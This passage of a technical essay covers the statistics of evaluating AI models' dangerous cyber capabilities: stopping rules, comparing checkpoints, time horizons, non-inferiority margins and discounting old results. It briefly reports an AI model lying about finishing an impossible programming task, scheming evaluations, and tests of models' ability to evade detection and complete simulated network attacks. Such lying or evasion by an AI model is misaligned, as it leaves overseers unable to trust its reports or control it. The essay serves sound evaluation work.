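*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, AISI software that updates a Bayesian estimate of the rate being measured as results arrive. It stops testing when the 97 percent credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. Given the prior and the data, this interval has a 97 percent probability of containing the rate. The software applies this rule to both single questions and groups of questions. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, a target width of 5 percentage points removed 57 to 97 percent of the trials. The final scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.6 points.

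The lowest success rate in those settings was about 5 percent, so none of them involved rare successes. Precision of 5 points is too coarse for a dangerous capability that succeeds 1 percent of the time. With a uniform prior on a single task, the interval would be narrow enough to stop the test after 68 failures and no successes, which a model with a 1 percent success rate would produce half the time. Optstop guards against this by multiplying the interval's width by five when estimated performance is below 1 percent. In the same example, the test would then need 348 trials without a success, which the same model would produce only 3 percent of the time.

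#### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Many Bayesians hold that the rule for stopping a test shouldn't affect the conclusions drawn from it. Pilditch supports the method by citing the Stopping Rule Principle, under which conclusions should depend only on the prior and the data. Suppose two evaluators with the same prior each see three successes in 40 trials, but one planned to run 40 trials and the other planned to stop at the third success. Under the principle, they should reach the same conclusion, but an ordinary significance test would give them different p-values.

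The two approaches can agree. If an evaluator starts out certain that the rate is either 1 percent or 10 percent, and considers the two equally likely, then stopping when either one reaches 95 percent probability is the same as using Wald's test.

An evaluator who starts with a uniform prior and stops once there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 10 percent will stop after 28 clean trials, or after 45 with one success, 60 with two or 75 with three. These are almost the same stopping points as in the first example of repeated checking. Despite the 95 percent threshold, a model with a rate of exactly 10 percent would pass 11 percent of the time by trial 75. A Bayesian can answer that the prior treats a rate of exactly 10 percent as no more likely than any other. If models' rates were in fact spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, at least 95 percent of the clearances would be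 correct.

Both calculations are right, but only people who accept the prior can rely on the second. A regulator may not accept it, especially if the developer chose it. Successive versions of a model may well also cluster near a threshold. Evaluators who use a Bayesian safety test should therefore also report how often its stopping rule would clear a model at the threshold rate, which they can find by simulation.

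Pilditch cautions that the principle doesn't strictly apply to optstop's decisions about single questions, because the prior for those decisions depends on the data. Pilditch also reports that in simulations of right-or-wrong scoring, nominal 94 percent intervals contained the true rate only about 80 percent of the time.

### One error budget for many versions

A valid test of one version doesn't limit the errors over a series of versions. If each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across 20 harmless versions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. At the 2.3 percent rate in the worked example of Wald's test, the chance is still 37 percent.

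The Bonferroni correction would allow each of the 20 versions a false-alarm rate of only 0.25 percent, which keeps the total within 5 percent. In the betting picture, the evaluator splits the first dollar into 20 stakes of five cents, and each has to grow to $20. With Wald's test, clearing a model would still take only 32 clean trials. Declaring danger would take three successes within 13 trials or four within 38, instead of two within 19. The average time to catch a model with a 10 percent success rate would nearly double.

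That is a poor trade if a false alarm only leads to more testing. Misses accumulate in the same way, and they matter more when a developer can submit one checkpoint after another until one passes. If each dangerous checkpoint has a 5 percent chance of being missed, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 percent. Lowering the miss rate for each checkpoint to 0.25 percent raises the number of clean trials needed from 31 to 63. When a developer could release any version that passes, those extra trials are more useful than protection against false alarms.

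Often nobody knows how many versions there will be. The evaluator can then give version number *k* a share equal to 5 percent divided by *k*(*k* + 1), because these shares never add up to more than 5 percent. The first version gets 2.5 percent and needs 39 clean trials, while the twentieth gets 0.012 percent and needs 95. The number of trials needed rises slowly, but the evaluator has to count every version tested, including those the developer never releases.

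### Starting again with a new version

A sequential test can continue as long as the version stays the same, but the score should go back to zero when the version changes. Suppose an old version fails 25 trials in a row and the developer then replaces it with one that succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the evaluator carries the score over, six more failures will clear the new version. The chance of a miss is then 53 percent instead of the intended 5 percent, because the new version will fail six trials in a row that often.

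The betting guarantee still holds after the model changes, though it supports a weaker conclusion. Reaching $20 across both versions lets us reject the claim that each had a success rate of at least 10 percent. But that claim would be false even if only the old version were below 10 percent, and the decision is about the new one.

Li and colleagues explain why no better stopping rule can avoid this. If the success rate can change arbitrarily between trials, past results provide no information about the next one. Their method works because the chance of finding a new kind of failure can only fall as the list of known failures grows, so an old upper bound remains valid. But a model update can raise the success rate as well as lower it, so using old results for a new version requires an assumption about how similar the two versions are, which the evaluator has to justify separately.

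Restarting also requires knowing that the version has changed, which a provider may not announce. Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both hedge against an unknown starting point by dividing the stake among games that begin at different trials. This helps detect a capability that appears partway through, but failures by the old model still aren't evidence about the new one. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies sequential testing to the change itself, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms when the model has stayed the same.

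## Telling a change between versions from luck

An evaluator who tests two versions from a fresh start has two counts to compare. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 show how little an evaluator can learn from two sets of ten runs.

| Simulated network | Earlier checkpoint (reported in April) | Newer checkpoint (reported in May) |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
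| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

### Which version produced which count

AISI wrote in April that the model could not complete the Cooling Tower network, a simulated industrial control system, but didn't give the number of attempts. The figure of ten comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, whose *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives 0 of 10 for every model except the newer checkpoint.

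Epoch AI also explains that Anthropic gave its partner companies the newer checkpoint on April 7. The 3 in 10 result that AISI published that month therefore came from a weaker model than the one the partners were using. Some people who argued that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the earlier checkpoint.

GPT-5.5 has three published success counts on The Last Ones. The system card (safety report) OpenAI released with the model in April gave 1 success in 10. AISI's report at the end of April gave 2 in 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, AISI gave 3 in 10 and did not explain the change.

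AISI may have tested more than one variant. OpenAI had supplied a launch checkpoint and another that refused fewer requests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* labels the OpenAI line in AISI's May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, that variant's training mainly made it more permissive rather than more capable, though a model that refuses less may still finish more attacks. Extra runs or corrected scoring could also explain the change.

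Luck alone would be enough to explain the differences between the three counts. A model with a fixed success rate of 20 percent would succeed 1, 2 or 3 times in 77 percent of ten-run tests. If the three counts came from separate runs of one version, they would add up to 6 successes in 30 runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 39 percent for the success rate. But if the counts share runs, adding them would count some runs twice.

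### What the two counts show

On The Last Ones, 3 successes in 10 runs are compatible with true rates of 7 to 65 percent, and 6 in 10 with 26 to 88 percent. These ranges overlap a lot, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether the rates differ. For example, 13 successes in 42 runs give a range of 18 to 47 percent, and 25 in 42 give 43 to 74 percent. Those ranges overlap slightly, yet luck would produce a difference that large only about 2 percent of the time.

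Fisher's exact test compares the counts directly. If both checkpoints had the same success rate on The Last Ones, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 runs. Six or more would fall among the newer checkpoint's ten runs 18.5 percent of the time, and among the older checkpoint's ten equally often. The total, 37 percent, is the p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the version made no difference. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5 percent.

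The p-value for Cooling Tower is 21 percent, assuming AISI ran the earlier checkpoint ten times. With only five runs, it would be 51 percent.

A confidence interval for the change in success rate is more informative than a p-value. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates, puts the change on The Last Ones between a fall of 12 percentage points and a rise of 60. This result doesn't prove a rise, but it is far from showing that nothing changed. With uniform priors, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate is 90 percent on The Last Ones and 95 percent on Cooling Tower. Someone deciding whether to tighten safeguards could reasonably act on those probabilities without waiting for statistical significance.

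The newer checkpoint's three completed attacks on Cooling Tower prove that it can finish that network, because one genuine success is enough, whatever the earlier checkpoint did. The earlier checkpoint may also have had the ability, since its ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent. AISI added that the earlier checkpoint got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network, so its failures were weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial controls.

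### How many runs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. If the true success rate rose from 30 to 60 percent, ten runs of each version would produce a significant result only 12 percent of the time. If the older version succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs, the newer one would need 9 successes for the difference to be significant, or 5 if the older version never succeeded. Any significant rise in such a test is at least 50 percentage points, so it would overstate a true rise of 30 points by at least 20.

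The table gives the approximate number of runs per version for 80 percent power, using the standard bell-curve formula.

| True change in success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 30% to 90% | 10 |
| 0% to 30% | 22 |
| 30% to 60% | 42 |
| 1% to 10% | 100 |
| 30% to 40% | 356 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

Fisher's test is more conservative than this formula and would require about 49 runs instead of 42. If an evaluator decides in advance to look only for a rise, the formula gives about 33 runs.

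An institute could have afforded 42 runs of each checkpoint. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so 84 runs for both checkpoints would cost about $7,000. Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, according to The Decoder, which would bring the total to about $36,000.

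Running only the newer version more often would not have been enough. Even if unlimited runs had shown that its success rate was exactly 60 percent, the older checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 runs would still be compatible with the same rate. An evaluator who expects to compare versions should therefore run each one more often while it is available, or keep access to the old one. Alternating runs of the two versions on the same setup also helps, because otherwise a change in the tools or servers could look like a change in the model.

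### Using the same tasks for both versions

When the claim is about hacking tasks in general, variation in difficulty between tasks adds a lot of noise. Much of this noise cancels if both versions attempt the same tasks and the evaluator analyses the difference in their scores on each task.

Suppose each version attempts the same 70 tasks once, and the old version solves 35 while the new one solves 42. Fisher's test, which treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.3. McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the versions' results differ. If the new version solved eight tasks that the old one failed, and failed one that the old one solved, there are nine such tasks. If the versions were equally good, each of the nine would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur 4 percent of the time. If the same totals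 had come from 17 tasks that only the new version solved and 10 that only the old one solved, the p-value would be about 0.25, so evaluators need to publish results for each task as well as the totals.

With several attempts per task, the evaluator calculates the difference in success rate on each task and averages those differences. OpenAI's system card reports AISI's results on expert-level hacking tasks as 66.7 percent, plus or minus 15.9 points, for GPT-5.5 and 52.4 percent, plus or minus 19.2 points, for GPT-5.4. If those are 95 percent margins and the errors are independent, the 95 percent range for the difference is −11 to +39 points. If the two models tend to fail the same tasks, and the errors in their averages have a correlation of 0.8, the range shrinks to between 3 and 26 points. The 0.8 is an assumption, but anyone with the task-by-task scores could calculate the actual correlation.

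Pairing doesn't help when each version has ten runs on a single network, because the fourth run of one version has no connection to the fourth run of the other, and both sets already share the same network. For a claim about more than the networks tested, two networks provide only two pairs. Even if the new version does better on every task, it takes six tasks to get a p-value below 5 percent from the direction of the changes alone.

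In its comparison of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), AISI gave every model the same 70 short hacking tasks and five attempts at each. It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also compared models on its simulated networks, but treated those results as weaker evidence because it has so few networks.

### Counting steps instead of completed attacks

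Counting the steps completed in each run can reveal a change that counting only finished attacks would miss. For the earlier example of a 32-step attack with equally hard steps, the table shows roughly how many runs of each version are needed to detect an improvement with 80 percent power.

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing | Runs per version, counting finished attacks | Runs per version, counting steps |
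|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 0.08% to 3% | 240 | 32 |
| 90% to 95% | 3% to 19% | 62 | 36 |
| 95% to 99% | 19% to 72% | 13 | 12 |

Counting steps helps most when hardly any run finishes. By the time most runs finish, it offers almost nothing.

Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but AISI reported that it averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22, which fits with it completing a similar number of attacks to Mythos Preview. A reader would need the number of steps in each run to test such differences. AISI's charts show the average and a band from the worst run to the best, which isn't a confidence interval and tends to widen as runs are added.

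The steps also aren't equally hard. McFadyen and colleagues group the 32 steps into nine milestones, from reconnaissance to reaching a protected database. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that one can't tell from such a record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

### Time horizons

AISI also combines results from many short tasks into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a human expert would need. METR developed the method for software tasks, and *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applied it to five sets of hacking tasks. The calculation goes like this:

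1. Give each task a length *t*. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others.
2. Run each model on the tasks under the same conditions. AISI caps every attempt at 2.5 million tokens.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which sets the log-odds of success equal to *a* − *b* log₂ *t*. The value of *b* shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses the chosen reliability. The log-odds of 80 percent are ln 4, so the 80 percent horizon is 2^((*a* − ln 4)/*b*).
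5. Plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve, which gives the doubling time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. The horizon at 50 percent reliability is always longer. If *b* is 1, it is 2.6 times as long.

AISI estimates the uncertainty in the horizon with 1,000 hierarchical resamples. For each one, it draws tasks at random with replacement, then draws runs of those tasks in the same way and recalculates the horizon. The uncertainty range is the middle 95 percent of the 1,000 results. Because both the tasks and the runs vary between resamples, the range reflects the choice of tasks as well as luck between runs.

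In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the later one. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's data on software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above AISI's trend, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

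Leaving out one model at a time can't reveal an error that affects all the models. If every estimate of human time were twice as long as it should be, the horizons would be wrong but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the estimates for the longest tasks were too long, progress would look faster than it was. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, which take experts at least 8 hours, and the horizon estimates for the newest models depend heavily on those tasks.

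#### When models reach the top of the suite

Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks on every attempt, even with the low token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap. Results like these show that the horizon is long but give almost no information about how long. The fitted curve has to extend beyond the longest task, which takes 12 hours, and resampling can't create long-task failures that never occurred.

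If the tasks are treated as a random sample, solving six out of six gives a lower bound of only 61 percent on the share of similar tasks the model can solve. Raising that bound to 80 percent would take 14 out of 14. The estimate of a longer horizon therefore relies on the results from shorter tasks and assumes that the curve keeps the same shape.

A suite in this state also can't compare two versions, because if both score close to 100 percent, a large improvement may not change the score. AISI keeps the token cap low partly so that horizons remain measurable, although this understates what the models can do. The longer-term solution is harder tasks, and AISI has since built harder networks, including Zero Energy.

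### Pooling evidence from several suites

The two networks provide an example of pooling. An evaluator can shuffle the runs between checkpoints within each network and add up the newer checkpoint's successes. The total would be nine or more by luck 3.4 percent of the time. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction gives a p-value of 7 percent, compared with 37 and 21 percent for the networks separately. The pooled result is still not significant, but it is stronger evidence than either network gives alone because both point the same way. The evaluator has to include every suite that tested both versions, because picking only those that show a rise would bias the result.

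Epoch AI pooled far more data by putting scores from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks on one scale. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, and newer ones made the gap visible.

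The fifteen benchmarks are not fully independent. Two of those behind the large jump, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, include flaws in the same JavaScript engine. The scores also come from different developers and testers, some of whom counted a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts worked. Epoch AI had to read some values off published charts, and it couldn't use the Cooling Tower successes because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps. Even so, a lead that appears on many benchmarks is much harder to attribute to luck than three extra successes on one network. The lead is mostly in building exploits for known flaws, and Epoch AI found it less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at discovering new ones.

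### Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers often want to make the opposite claim, that a new version is no more dangerous than the last. The lack of a significant difference doesn't support that claim. The result on The Last Ones, with a p-value of 37 percent, is compatible with a rise of 60 points, and an evaluator who wanted to find no significant difference could run very few trials.

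Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable increase. The test assumes at the start that the new version exceeds the old one by at least that margin. The evaluator may claim "no worse" only if the upper bound on the increase is below the margin. Running too few trials tends to raise that bound, which makes the claim harder for the developer to support.

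Irregular described GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade detection as "essentially unchanged", at 52 percent compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 100 independent runs of each model, the 95 percent upper bound on the increase would be about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 runs of each, it would be about 5 points.

If two versions really have the same success rate, an 80 percent chance of passing requires roughly the following number of runs.

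| Success rate of both versions | Largest acceptable increase | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 310 |
| 50% | 5 points | 1,240 |
| 10% | 5 points | 450 |
| 1% | 1 point | 1,220 |

The margin has to suit the starting rate. An increase of 10 percentage points might be tolerable if the starting rate is 50 percent, but an increase from 1 percent to 11 percent makes success eleven times as likely.

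Published claims of this kind often lack a margin. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than earlier models, according to OpenAI's system card. The card doesn't define "substantially". On one test in the same evaluation, GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4. If an evaluator had set a margin of 10 points in advance, they could not have concluded that GPT-5.5 was no worse than GPT-5.4 on that test.

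Small increases can also add up. If ten successive versions each have a success rate 4 points higher than the last, all ten could pass a large enough test with a 5-point margin, and the tenth would be 40 points above the starting version. To prevent this, the evaluator can compare every new version with one fixed reference model, or also require its success rate to stay below an absolute limit.

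## How much weight old results keep

An evaluator who can afford 20 runs of a new model version may already have 50 runs of the version it replaces. Counting the old runs in full treats the two versions as the same model, but ignoring them discards evidence that may have cost thousands of dollars. How much the old runs should count depends first on whether the old version succeeded or failed.

### Why successes last longer than failures

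If the new version is at least as capable as the old one, any lower bound on the old version's success rate also applies to the new version. For example, if the old version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, its success rate was at least 8.7 percent at 95 percent confidence, and so is the new version's. The old upper bound of 61 percent doesn't apply to the new version, which could be much better. If the old version failed all ten runs, its upper bound is 26 percent, but the evaluator can't use that to bound the new version's rate without also assuming a limit on how much it has improved.

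New versions are usually at least as capable as old ones, because developers train them to do more. Failures also become weaker evidence while the weights stay the same, since someone may find a better prompt or pay for a larger token budget, but those improvements can't invalidate a genuine success.

A newer version may lose a dangerous capability if the developer removes material on the subject from the training data, or sells a smaller and cheaper model under the same product name. Training a model to refuse more can also make an old success hard to repeat, though the model may still have the skill. If the old success rate was high, ten runs are usually enough to check for a loss.

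The asymmetry mostly disappears for propensity. Developers try to train harmful behaviour away and sometimes introduce it by accident, so its rate can rise or fall between versions. An old incident is therefore weaker evidence about the next version than an old success at a task.

### Counting old trials in part

In *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, Ibrahim and Chen (2000) proposed a way to give old data partial weight. Their power prior raises the likelihood of the old results (how probable those results are at each possible success rate) to a power *a*₀ between 0 and 1. The evaluator then updates this prior with the new results. For counts of successes and failures, this amounts to multiplying both old counts by *a*₀, the discount weight. The old trials count in full when *a*₀ is 1 and not at all when it is 0.

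With a uniform initial prior, *n*₀ old failures, *n* new failures and no successes, the 95 percent upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/(*a*₀*n*₀ + *n* + 1))

The table applies this to an old version that failed all 50 of its trials. The third column is for a new version that has failed 20 trials. The last two columns are instead for an evaluator who will clear the new version as soon as its upper bound falls below 10 percent.

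| Discount weight | Old failures counted | Upper bound after 20 new failures | New failures needed for clearance | Chance that a version with a true rate of 10% gets clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.1% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 6.3% | 3 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 9.2% | 18 | 15% |
| 0 | 0 | 13.3% | 28 | 5% |

Even a weight of 0.5 would usually clear a new version that had risen to exactly the level of concern. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in *From priors to performance*, a review of these methods for medical research, that careless borrowing from old data biases estimates and raises the false positive rate when the old and new data conflict. When the claim being tested is that a capability is absent, a false positive means that a dangerous model passes.

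### The best weight depends on how far the rate has moved

For 26 years the power prior had no formula for its weight, so statisticians mostly tried several values or let the data choose. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the weight that gives the best predictions of the new data on average. For a single success rate, it is

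*a*₀ = 1/(1 + 2*n*₀*D*)

*D* measures how different the old rate *p*₀ is from the new rate *p*:

*D* = *p*₀ ln(*p*₀/*p*) + (1 − *p*₀) ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*))

Multiplying the weight by *n*₀ gives the number of new trials that the old ones are worth. If the rate hasn't changed, *D* is zero and every old trial counts in full. If the rate has changed, the old trials are worth at most 1/(2*D*) new ones, however many there are.

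| Old rate | New rate | Worth of 50 old trials | Worth of 1,000 old trials | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50 | 1,000 | none |
| 1% | 2% | 38 | 138 | 160 |
| 5% | 10% | 19 | 29 | 30 |
| 1% | 10% | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 30% | 50% | 5 | 6 | 6 |

If the rate went from 30 to 50 percent, increasing the number of old trials from 50 to 1,000 adds less than one trial's worth of information. Using all 1,000 at full weight would be far worse than using none, because they would keep the estimate near 30 percent long after the new results showed a higher rate.

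Reznik also shows that discounting all the old data is better than keeping a small part of it at full weight, because the full set gives a less noisy estimate of the old rate. The weight doesn't need to shrink as new trials come in, since each new trial already reduces the old data's share of the total.

*D* is hard to know because it depends on the new success rate, which the evaluator is trying to find out. Reznik suggests estimating *D* from the differences among several earlier studies or from plausible scenarios. A rough guess is good enough, because predictions get only slightly worse if the weight is off by a factor of two. In exact calculations, the best weight was within 2 to 11 percent of the formula's, but these covered success rates between 20 and 50 percent, so the rows for rare successes are less certain. The formula also doesn't treat underestimating a danger as worse than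 overestimating it, so for a safety claim, the weight it gives is better used as a maximum.

#### Letting the data choose

Adaptive methods estimate the weight from how well the old and new results agree. In the normalized power prior, the weight has its own prior distribution, and the evaluator updates it along with the success rate.

Small samples contain very little information about the weight. Suppose the evaluator starts with all weights from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the average is 0.5, and the old version failed all 50 trials. If the new version fails all 20 of its trials, the average weight rises only to 0.59. If it succeeds once, the average is 0.51. If it succeeds five times, there should be little doubt that something has changed, but the average is still about 0.2, so the 50 old failures still count as roughly ten.

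Results with no successes can't show that the two versions are alike. A new version with a 5 percent success rate would fail all 20 trials 36 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent rate would do so 12 percent of the time. According to Reznik, other statisticians have proved that as the samples grow, the estimated weight falls to zero if the rates differ at all, but doesn't rise to 1 if they are identical. In the example, even an unlimited number of new failures would raise the average weight only to 0.66.

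### Weights that halve with each version

An evaluator with results from many versions of a model needs to decide how much each version's trials should count. A simple rule is to halve a trial's weight each time the version changes. The current version's trials then count in full, the previous version's count half, and the version before that counts a quarter. With 20 trials per version, the weighted total is 20 + 10 + 5 + …, which never exceeds 40.

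| Versions tested, all without a success | Trials' worth with halving weights | Upper bound | Upper bound if every trial counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 30 | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 35 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 39 | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| No limit | 40 | 7.0% | approaches 0% |

Under this rule, the bound never falls below about 7 percent, however long the clean history is. Most of the benefit comes from the version just before the current one. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 150 clean trials on every version.

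*Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) recommends that medical researchers report how much each old source contributes as well as the total. If an AI evaluator writes "39 trials' worth, of which 20 are from the current version", readers can decide for themselves how much weight to give the older results.

### Deriving the weight from an assumed drift

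Halving the weight of old results with each new version is arbitrary without an assumption about how the model's success rate changes. When every trial fails and success rates are low, halving is about right if the rate doubles with each version. The previous version's rate was then half the current one, so each of its failures is half as strong as evidence against a given current rate. More generally, if the rate grows by a factor of *g* with each version, the weight should fall by a factor of *g*.

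AISI estimates that the time horizon for hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, which gives some idea of how large *g* could be. If the fitted curve has a slope of 1, each doubling multiplies the odds of success on a fixed task by 2.7, and a year of progress multiplies them by about 13. At that rate, 50 failures from a year ago count as about four failures today.

The rate may also move unpredictably in both directions. A common model of this treats the log-odds of success as a random walk, which takes a random step with standard deviation τ at each new version. After *k* versions, *n*₀ old trials at a rate near *p* are worth approximately

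1/(1/*n*₀ + *k*τ²*p*(1 − *p*))

This has the same form as Reznik's result, with the expected drift in place of the known difference. If τ = 0.5, a typical step moves a 10 percent success rate to about 6 or 15 percent. Twenty trials are worth 14 after one new version and 11 after two. But 200 trials are worth only 36 after one new version, whereas halving would count them as 100. A fixed discount gives a large old test too much weight, because running more trials on the old version doesn't reduce uncertainty about what changed afterwards.

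With 20 trials on every version, the evidence under this drift model levels off at about 41 trials' worth, almost the same as when the weight of old results is halved with each new version. If τ is 1, it levels off at 28. Both figures rely on a bell-curve approximation that works poorly when nearly every trial fails, so an evaluator who has seen no successes should calculate the bound by simulation.

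A record with no successes also provides very little information about the drift. Suppose a model's success rate rises tenfold with each version, from 0.001 percent in the first to 1 percent in the fourth. Twenty trials on each of these versions would have an 80 percent chance of producing no successes, but if the trend continued, the fifth version would succeed in 10 percent of its runs. Abilities can also jump in ways that no smooth drift would predict. This happened on Zero Energy, where giving any weight to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have made the forecast for GPT-6 Astra worse.

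### Assuming only what the evaluator can defend

Engineers who assess safety software have the same problem when, for example, a nuclear plant replaces its emergency shutdown system. They rarely have evidence for a complete prior distribution, and one chosen for mathematical convenience may make the system look safer than the evidence supports. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few probabilities an assessor can defend. The assessor then reports the most pessimistic result from all the priors consistent with those probabilities.

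Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what this implies for evidence from an old system. The assessor has to supply two things:

- a belief about how often the old system fails
- a probability *c* that the new system fails no more often than the old one.

If the old failure rate is known to be *p*, the worst-case average failure rate for the new system before any tests is 1 − *c*(1 − *p*), because the remaining probability, 1 − *c*, could all belong to a system that fails every time.

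For a dangerous capability, the worrying event is a model's success, so *c* is the probability that the new version succeeds no more often than the old one. The table shows the method's results for an old version with a known success rate of 1 percent.

| Confidence that the new rate is no higher | Worst-case average rate before testing | After 20 clean trials of the new version | With unlimited clean trials |
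|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 1.02% | 1% |
| 90% | 11% | 1.2% | 1% |
| 50% | 51% | 2.3% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 6.2% | 1% |

The first few new trials help a great deal because they quickly rule out the worst possibilities, but the figure stops falling at 1 percent. The assessor has said that the new version is no worse than the old one, so it could be just as bad, and under the worst-case prior no number of clean trials can exclude that. These figures are averages over the remaining uncertainty, so they are weaker claims than a 95 percent bound of the same size.

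To get below this floor, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system, such as some probability that it can't fail at all. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old failure rate is at most 0.1 percent and 90 percent sure that the new system is no worse. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case average failure rate is still 0.1 percent. If the assessor also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the old system is perfect, the average falls to 0.004 percent. The equivalent for an AI model would be a well-supported belief that the old version could not do the task at all, which a short run of failures doesn't provide.

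#### How little the old record adds

Even a detailed record of the old system may save few tests. Littlewood and colleagues consider an old system with an average failure rate of about 0.1 percent and a full distribution for the uncertainty around it. If they are 90 percent confident that the new system is no worse, they need 100,000 tests without a failure to claim a rate of 0.0114 percent. An ordinary 99 percent confidence bound, which uses no old evidence, needs about 40,000. If they are completely confident, 100,000 tests without a failure support a claim of 0.0026 percent, for which the ordinary bound needs about 175,000. A 10 percent doubt about the new system was enough to cancel the benefit of the old record, though the comparison is rough because their method limits an average and the ordinary method gives a confidence bound.

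Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even for someone who is certain that the new system is better. In their example with complete confidence, this method would give an average failure rate about a third of the worst-case figure after 100,000 tests without a failure. The two systems may have the same distribution before testing, but as successful tests accumulate, the method lowers its estimate as though the new system were as likely as the old one to be extremely good, which the assessor never claimed to know.

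A longer failure-free record for the old system can even reduce confidence in the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes a case where this starts after about 500 million failure-free uses of the old system. Someone can be 90 percent confident overall while all their doubt falls on cases in which the old system was excellent and the new one isn't. The longer the old system goes without a failure, the more likely those cases become.

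They avoid this with a stronger assumption, "unconditional improvement", under which the probability that the new system is no worse doesn't depend on the old system's true rate. The assumption suits a change such as adding an independent safety monitor. It would also suit adding an output filter while leaving the model's weights unchanged, because a filter that can only block outputs can't create harmful ones.

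The old record then helps, up to a limit. Suppose an evaluator is 90 percent confident in the improvement and beforehand had some lower confidence that the harmful rate was at most 0.1 percent both with and without the filter. Even an unlimited number of clean trials without the filter would guarantee only 90 percent confidence that the harmful rate with the filter is below 1 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take a further 83 clean trials with the filter, compared with the 299 that the ordinary bound requires.

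This assumption is usually false for a new version with more training, because evaluators expect that version to be more capable. A realistic value of *c* might be 10 percent or less, and the worst-case method then gives almost all the weight to new trials. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another, so an evaluator can't reuse it when the claim changes. The method also doesn't protect against a wrong model of the trials. Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to trials that may not be independent, and find that a record with no failures can justify less confidence than a record with some.

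### What makes a result expire

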